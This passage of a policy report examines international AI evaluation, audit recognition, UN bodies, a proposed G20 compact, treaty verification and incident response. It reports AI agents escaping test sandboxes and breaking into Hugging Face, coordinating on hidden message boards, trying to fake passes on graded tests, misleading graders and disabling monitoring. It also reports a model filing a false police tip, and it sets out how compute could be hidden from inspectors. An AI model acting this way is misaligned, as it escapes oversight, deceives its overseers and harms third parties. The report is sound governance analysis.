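The exercises have also given some countries much more control than others. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but the records show that Singapore ran them. The AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya was well placed to spot mistakes in Kiswahili but did not control the grading system. Canada has no record of running a model either, so a lack of money is not the whole explanation,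 and both countries may have chosen their roles. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and lead part of the work. That would be worth the extra cost, because an institute that can't repeat a test has to take the result on trust.

The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after it. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose tests, draw out a model's best performance and keep logs. The network can improve evaluation methods, but it can't make a developer hand over a model. Its exercises relied mostly on open-weight models, so they provide little evidence about whether ten governments could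 share access to an unreleased model without a leak.

### Accepting each other's audits and inspecting together

Under mutual recognition, a developer audited in one country would not need the same audit in another. The European Union and the United States already rely on each other's inspections of many drug factories. For frontier AI, the main benefit would be sparing scarce assessors from repeating each other's work.

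One country could rely on another's audit only if both wanted the same question answered. If an audit checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, a European official could not determine from it whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The regulator relying on the audit would also need to know which version of the model the auditor tested and how, and be able to read the unredacted report. It would have to trust the other country to remove a bad auditor.

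Countries could sensibly start by recognising each other's measurements while reaching their own verdicts. Regulators in Brussels and Tokyo could both accept a British finding that a model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and then set different limits. Recognising whole audits is riskier because developers could then look for lenient auditors abroad as well as at home. Regulators could guard against this by repeating a random part of the audits they accept.

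In a shared inspection, officials from several countries would examine a company together. Each would see the original evidence, so none would depend on another's summary. The host country would have to give foreign officials the right to enter, and everyone would have to agree on who could see which secrets. Close allies with experienced institutes could try this first, with a company that agreed to take part.

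### What the UN can and cannot do

The UN has two new bodies for AI, a scientific panel and a global dialogue, but neither carries out inspections. The UN General Assembly's *A/RES/79/325* (2025) directs the panel to summarise existing research in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel's 40 members can report the evidence to governments, but their task does not include testing models or examining companies' records.

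This is still valuable to countries without their own institute. The panel's first report, in July 2026, found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models (The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*). Its central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*). The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

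The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares the UN's AI panel with its climate panel, where governments review drafts and approve the summaries, and a full cycle takes six or seven years. The AI panel reports every year and is meant to be independent of governments. Annual reports suit a fast-moving subject, but governments can more easily ignore reports they never approved. Independence from industry may be harder to achieve, since four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

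The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought all 193 UN member states to Geneva in July 2026, giving countries without frontier developers a place to raise their concerns. In the consultations beforehand, governments' top priority was help building their own AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first. The dialogue does not cover military AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. Its current mandate allows only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

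### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to get further through the G20, a group of the world's largest economies that includes both the United States and China. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the group's leaders to agree in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four guardrails:

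- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third guardrail could make the most difference if the final text specifies who the experts are and what they can see. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

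In September Burnham cited the small working groups that the G20 formed during the 2008 financial crisis, which set principles for each country to carry out (ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026)). A similar compact would be much quicker to agree than a treaty, but each government would largely judge its own compliance.

The G20 has been able to agree on shared language about AI. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of race or rivalry in their passages on AI. But the principles the G20 adopted in 2019 were non-binding, and the AI race continued.

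The immediate problem is getting American support. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Without the United States, the compact could still set a standard for its members, but it would leave out the country with the most frontier developers.

### How rivals could check a treaty

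Suppose two rival governments agree that neither will allow a training run above 10^26 operations without notifying the other. Each has to assume the other might cheat. Inspectors can't search every computer for a forbidden model, but they can count specialised chips and check how those chips have been used, because a run of that size needs thousands of them working for months.

A count of chips would start from chipmakers' sales records. Inspectors would then visit data centres and compare the chips' serial numbers with the declared list. Satellite images and electricity use can help them find large undeclared sites.

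A tamper-evident log at each site would record every job. Each entry would contain a short fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry would alter all the later fingerprints. If the operator gave inspectors the newest fingerprint every day, it couldn't rewrite last month's record without their noticing. It could still make a false entry, for instance by labelling a secret training run as customer service.

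Hardware attestation, which secure enclaves already use to show what software is running, makes it harder to lie about how chips are used. A chip could also sign a count of the computations it has performed. But a rival country might suspect that the chip's maker had kept a copy of the signing key, or that the owner had altered the chip, so inspectors would want to take apart a random sample of chips.

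They could also have the operator repeat random pieces of its declared work. A genuine piece of training, rerun from the same saved weights and data, should produce nearly the same result. If 5% of the declared pieces were false, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

Several teams should inspect, each with its own equipment, because one team might be incompetent, bribed or spying. If three teams each had an 80% chance of detecting a violation, and their mistakes were unrelated, at least one would detect it 99% of the time. The advantage disappears if all three rely on the same faulty instrument. The host country will worry that the instruments are bugged, so the inspectors could bring ten identical devices and let the host choose one for the inspection and take the other nine apart.

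Checking compliance with a treaty would be even harder than checking a company at the highest assurance level described by Brundage and colleagues, because a government can help a company cheat.

### What could hide in one data centre

Consider an invented data centre with 100,000 chips. Over 90 days, its capacity is:

100,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 216 million chip-hours

The operator declares how it used 212 million of them. Suppose inspectors can't tell whether it has overstated each kind of work by 5%, or whether the chips it says were idle really were.

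| Use | Declared chip-hours (millions) | Chip-hours that could be hidden (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Training a declared model | 100 | 5 |
| Answering customers | 80 | 4 |
| Research experiments | 25 | 1.25 |
| Repairs and idle time | 7 | 7 |
| Unexplained | None | 4 |
| Total | 212 | 21.25 |

If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and training achieves 40% of that, the largest hidden run is:

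21.25 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 0.4 × 10^15 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

The accounts leave less than 2% of capacity unexplained, but that could conceal a run three times the size at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. The run would be under a third of the treaty's limit, but if the operator continued it for a year, it would reach about 1.2 × 10^26 operations and exceed the limit.

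Power meters could confirm that idle chips were idle, and repeated samples of work might reduce the possible overstatement from 5% to 1%. The largest hidden run would then fall to about 8.7 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, or 3.5 × 10^25 in a year.

None of this would reveal a second, undeclared site. A run of 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 90 days needs about 9,800 of these chips, which would draw about 14 megawatts at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each with cooling. That is a tenth of what the declared data centre uses and much easier to disguise as ordinary industry. The original count of chips therefore matters more than the precision of the logs.

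A fixed limit would also become less useful as training methods improved. If developers needed half as much computing each year to reach a given ability, the limit would have to fall from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^25 after two years to prevent the same models from being trained. More computing than that could be hidden in the original accounts. A treaty based on computing could plausibly control the largest training runs for a few years, but it would need regular revision and could not stop every dangerous model.

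### What stands in the way

Oversight could expose the secrets of both companies and governments. A detailed log would show a company's rivals how much it spends on training compared with serving customers. Some data centres also do military or intelligence work. Exempting them from a treaty would leave an obvious place for a forbidden training run, but including them would require each government to admit its rival's inspectors to some of its most sensitive sites.

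American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China. A Chinese company with smuggled chips could not declare them without revealing that someone had broken those controls, and the Chinese government might suspect that the real purpose of a chip count was to enforce the controls. The treaty would probably need an amnesty for chips already in use, which the US government would dislike.

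Unequal expertise could prevent some countries from taking a full part in a worldwide agreement. A country that can't interpret an inspection report has to rely on another country's judgement. The UN panel reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Even so, the American testing centre receives only about $10 million a year, around an eighth of the British institute's budget.

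Open-weight models make joint testing easy, because every institute can run its own copy. They also limit what a treaty can do, because nobody can recall the copies and people in any country can remove the safeguards. Governments that wanted to prevent this would have to test a model before its release, so a treaty covering only training would not be enough.

Rivalry between the United States and China makes all these problems worse. When the UN chose its scientific panel, an American representative said the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, the Inquirer reported. China is promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably be based in Shanghai. By the summer of 2026, 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it. Two competing groups of countries could end up with separate standards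 and no inspections of each other.

Estonia's Rein Tammsaar, who co-chaired the UN dialogue, said in allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* that the frontier developers are basically in two countries. This concentration helps in one respect, because an agreement between those two would cover most of the danger, and they would not have to wait for the other 191 UN members.

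### Whether national rules should come first

The case for starting with national oversight is that only governments can force a company to allow inspections, and they do it through national law. An American statute could cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI without China's consent. National regulators would also learn which tests and reports are useful before countries wrote them into a treaty that is hard to amend. A government with no inspectors of its own has little to contribute to a shared inspection, and it can hardly promise other countries that its companies will obey a limit it cannot enforce.

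The argument against relying on national rules is that AI crosses borders more easily than inspectors do. A country with no frontier developer can restrict sales, as the EU can, but a sales ban does not affect a model that a foreign company uses only internally. Countries with frontier developers may hesitate to slow them down if a rival might not do the same. Two rivals could both prefer a mutual limit to a race, and still race because neither can see what the other is doing.

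In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Rebecca Finlay, who leads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, cites aviation as an example of what shared rules can achieve. In 1944, governments created a UN agency that replaced a patchwork of national rules with a single framework, and Finlay credits it with contributing to a dramatic fall in accidents. But airlines needed foreign governments' permission to land, so every country had a reason to join and a way to keep out unsafe aircraft. AI developers need no such permission to train a model in their own country. National authorities also still do most of the enforcement in aviation, so the example supports common standards backed by strong domestic regulators.

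National rules should come first where a government already has the power to act, particularly on inspections and access to unreleased models. But governments should also start developing ways to check compliance with a treaty, without waiting for those rules to work. Reliable chip counts and trusted inspection equipment will take years to develop, and countries may want a treaty at short notice after a serious accident.

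## Acting on findings and incidents

Oversight protects people only if someone acts on its warnings. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff traced the activity to AI agents taking a hacking test, and the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face.

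### What has to follow a finding

A finding needs a named owner, a deadline, a fix, a check of that fix by someone other than the developer, and a decision on whether the model may stay in use. OpenAI seems to have had no clear owner for one such finding. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using an improvised message board and some forbidden internet access, but in early July the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know the message board existed. A single owner might have connected the May sighting with the June alert.

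OpenAI had another warning on 5 July, when it found that agents had taken control of an internal service that provided them with software. The company took the service offline, rebuilt it, blocked the routes the agents had used and told the supplier about the flaw. It resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

The repair dealt with the routes OpenAI knew about. A better check would have tested whether agents could still get out by any route, with as much time as they had in the real test, because OpenAI later found that agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the message board. The check would also need enough runs. If agents escaped in 5% of runs before the fix, 20 clean runs afterwards would be weak evidence that the fix worked, and testers would want about 60.

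The deadline for acting on a finding or incident should depend on the danger. The EU gives large online platforms a month to answer their auditors, which would be reasonable for a vague policy but far too long for an agent with unauthorised internet access. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, it expects them to pause the activity. It is also specifying who can stop a model and who can approve its return. Under these rules, staff would probably have stopped the June test.

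OpenAI's plan gives no completion dates, and the review it describes came from the company's own safety group and a committee of its foundation's board. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, a claim that needs an outside check. In early October the company reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

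A decision to stop using a model has to cover closely related models as well. By 23 July OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, but on 29 July it found another version still running. A company can't reliably withdraw a model without a complete list of its copies and the models derived from it.

A developer that pauses work after an incident should need evidence to restart it. Anthropic paused some training after incidents of this kind and moved some teams off their usual work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each of these teams had to meet security criteria before going back. An outside assessor could check whether such criteria are met, and the person who approves the restart should not also be responsible for the launch date.

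### When audit results should lapse

Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. They would combine periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance with extra reviews after major changes or serious incidents. Software would continuously monitor the parts that change fastest, such as a product's settings. A workable schedule might look like this:

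| Element | What should end the result early | Otherwise, look again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Further training, or a much better way of drawing out its abilities | Before each release or wider internal use |
| Filters and monitoring | A relaxed setting, or a successful way around them | Automatically every day, with a thorough test every three months |
| Tools and permissions | New internet access or authority to act | At every change |
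| Users and uses | Access for a new group, or a sharp change in what people do with the model | Every three months |
| Security | A breach, or a move to different infrastructure | Every year, with attack tests in between |
| Governance | A broken commitment, or the loss of key safety staff | Every year |

Developers change their systems constantly, so if every change cancelled the whole audit, no audit would stay valid for long. A developer might also delay a security fix to keep its certificate. It would be better to cancel only the conclusions that depend on the changed part. A new filter, for example, should not affect a finding about whistleblowing. Urgent fixes should go ahead and be checked afterwards. The assessor should decide which conclusions a change affects, because the developer has an interest in keeping all of them.

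### What companies have to report

An incident can show that an audit missed something, but regulators may never hear about it. The reporting rules differ a good deal:

| | What counts | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control, or theft of or tampering with model weights, that causes death or injury; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, to a suitable authority such as the police |
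| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar events | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the company determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident happened |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under the Code, two days for critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

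The Hugging Face break-in shows how much the definition of a reportable incident matters. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were involved. If the AI Act covers a research model, the EU Code's five-day limit would have required a report by 25 July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that SB 53 counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in would not qualify on that ground because nobody was hurt.

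The deception category might still apply in California. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke this. OpenAI's agents tried to mislead an automated grader during a hacking test. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that qualifies, and the company makes the first judgement.

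Governor Newsom's September order asked officials to consider widening the definition to cover loss-of-control events. This would be a clear improvement. An event could count if a model left its permitted environment, gained access nobody had given it or disabled its monitoring, even if nobody was hurt.

A wider definition of an incident could also give a small office more reports than it can handle. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Companies could report the serious cases within days and list the rest in a quarterly log. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

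The public will learn little from the reports themselves, because SB 53 exempts them from records requests. Even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may be redacted, as CalMatters (2025) notes. From 2027, the emergency office must publish an anonymised summary each year. The summary would be much more useful if it included the dates when each incident began, when the company noticed it and when the victim heard about it.

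### A false police tip

Those dates were far apart when one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in or making purchases, but not submitting forms. On a police page about an unsolved murder, it wrote that it remembered seeing someone nearby who matched the description.

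According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police found that their system had marked the tip as spam and never sent it to investigators, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and nine more to report it. A 15-day deadline that starts at discovery would have made no difference, even if the law had covered such a minor incident. The rules also need to require companies to look for incidents, for example by scanning the records of any agent with live internet access within a day or two. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

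The tip was one of several incidents Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary) reports that the Trump administration said the same day that it was now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. A White House unit called this a national security duty, but *US requires AI companies to report incidents* (UA.News) found no mention of how anyone would check compliance or what the penalties would be.

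### How METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July and agreed terms for an outside investigation on 29 July. It invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators were allowed to examine.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Its seven questions covered which models took part, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they collaborated or hid what they did. OpenAI added the last question, which was whether the test had contributed to what happened. The terms excluded the warning signs in May, the agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned fixes. METR took no fee, and OpenAI could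 redact non-public information.

The researchers' access improved during the investigation. They expected to spend two days on site with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimated captured a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the agents' main message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. Being able to ask for more access was very valuable, and an agreement for future investigations should guarantee it.

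Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Most of the trouble began with tasks that were accidentally impossible, which led agents to look for ways to cheat.

OpenAI's report, published the same day, describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal answers. The outside researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would be graded so that they could fake a pass. If they are right, hiding the answers would do little to stop the cheating. Removing broken tasks should help in either case. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

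The investigation had a serious weakness. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The model sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing and played down their deception. The researchers saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. They should have another developer's model available next time, at least to repeat part of the analysis.

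They also could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. Restricting access quickly was sensible, but a company could keep one copy on a closed network for investigators.

Commenters on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to the investigation's narrow scope and OpenAI's control over its terms. One wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes, and a law requiring companies to grant it after sufficiently serious incidents. The researchers wrote that they stood by their conclusions, but that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A law requiring access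 would largely remove that worry.

### California's lawsuit

The investigation did not examine whether OpenAI had been negligent. In August a group of state attorneys general demanded more transparency from the company, and California subpoenaed it that autumn. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November.

The state claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safety, tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and created a public nuisance. It wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation.

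The penalties may matter least. If the court counted each of the 80 reported losses of control as one violation, the two named defendants would together pay $400,000, though it could count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would have far more effect, especially if the court appointed someone to check compliance.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. It says it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the state. Bonta's office says the company has not answered detailed questions about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

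The case could discourage honest reporting, because the state is using a count that OpenAI supplied. Other developers may search their records less carefully. But excusing every company that reports its own incidents would give companies little reason to prevent them. Under a compromise used by American aviation regulators, pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation if they report it promptly. AI regulators could similarly reduce penalties for prompt, complete reports and save the heaviest ones for concealment or repeated failures.

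### What gives findings force

| Lever | What it needs in order to work | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Prompt, specific disclosure and people who can judge it | Incidents that nobody discovers |
| Liability | A victim with a provable loss, and records that link it to the model | Near misses, and harms spread thinly over many people |
| Insurance | Policies that cover AI, data on past incidents, and a right to inspect | Losses above the policy's limit |
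| Procurement | A large buyer that is willing to leave, and a contract that covers incidents and fixes | Models the company never sells |
| Fines | A clear duty, proof of a breach, and an amount the company will notice | Vague duties that the company defines for itself |
| Orders to stop | Legal authority, a list of every copy, and a tested way to shut them down | Models whose weights are already public |

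Publicity has worked fastest so far. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified its first three break-ins, the earliest from April, according to Virtualization Review's *Now Claude AI Goes Rogue* (2026). Anthropic might have found them anyway, but in its announcement it mentioned OpenAI's disclosure and encouraged other laboratories to search too. Publicity is less useful for making sure a company finishes its repairs, because public attention fades.

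Liability can force a company to produce documents it would not publish, but it is slow. California sued four months after the break-in, and a trial could take years. Nobody acted on the police tip, so it would probably never have led to a successful claim. In California, a company can also cite an audit in its defence.

Brundage and colleagues recommend using insurance and public purchasing to encourage audits, but there is little evidence yet of how well either works for frontier AI. They want governments to decide on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require the frontier companies they buy from to carry explicit AI coverage. An insurer could then refuse to renew a company's policy until someone had checked its fix for a problem. Insurers would need reliable incident data to set prices, which is another reason to publish anonymised reports.

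They would also include audit requirements in government contracts, especially for health and defence. A hospital or ministry could require the company to report incidents within days, and reserve the right to stop using a model until an independent tester had approved the fix. The contract has to cover the company's internal work as well as the product, because a contract covering only the product would have had no effect on the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

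Fines work best when a duty is easy to verify, such as meeting a reporting deadline. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is small for a frontier developer, while the EU can fine companies a percentage of their turnover. But fines come long after the event and do not fix the model.

An order to stop is the only one of these measures that can contain an immediate danger, and it depends on preparation. OpenAI is still developing tools to halt tests across the whole company. A regulator should require developers to practise a shutdown, then check that every copy of the model has stopped. It should also set the conditions for a restart in advance, because pressure to resume will grow while the model is idle. For less urgent findings, a contract or insurance policy that sets a deadline for repairs would usually be more proportionate.

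### Signs that an oversight arrangement is failing

- Nobody can name the person responsible for an overdue fix.
- The developer says that it has solved a problem, but nobody else has tested the solution.
- Victims discover incidents before the developer does.
- Testing resumes before anyone understands why the last incident happened.
- The company still cites an audit of a system it has since changed.
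- Investigators can examine only the dates and questions that the company chose.
- The developer reports no incidents, but cannot show that it looked for any.
- Assessors keep finding serious problems, and no release is ever delayed.
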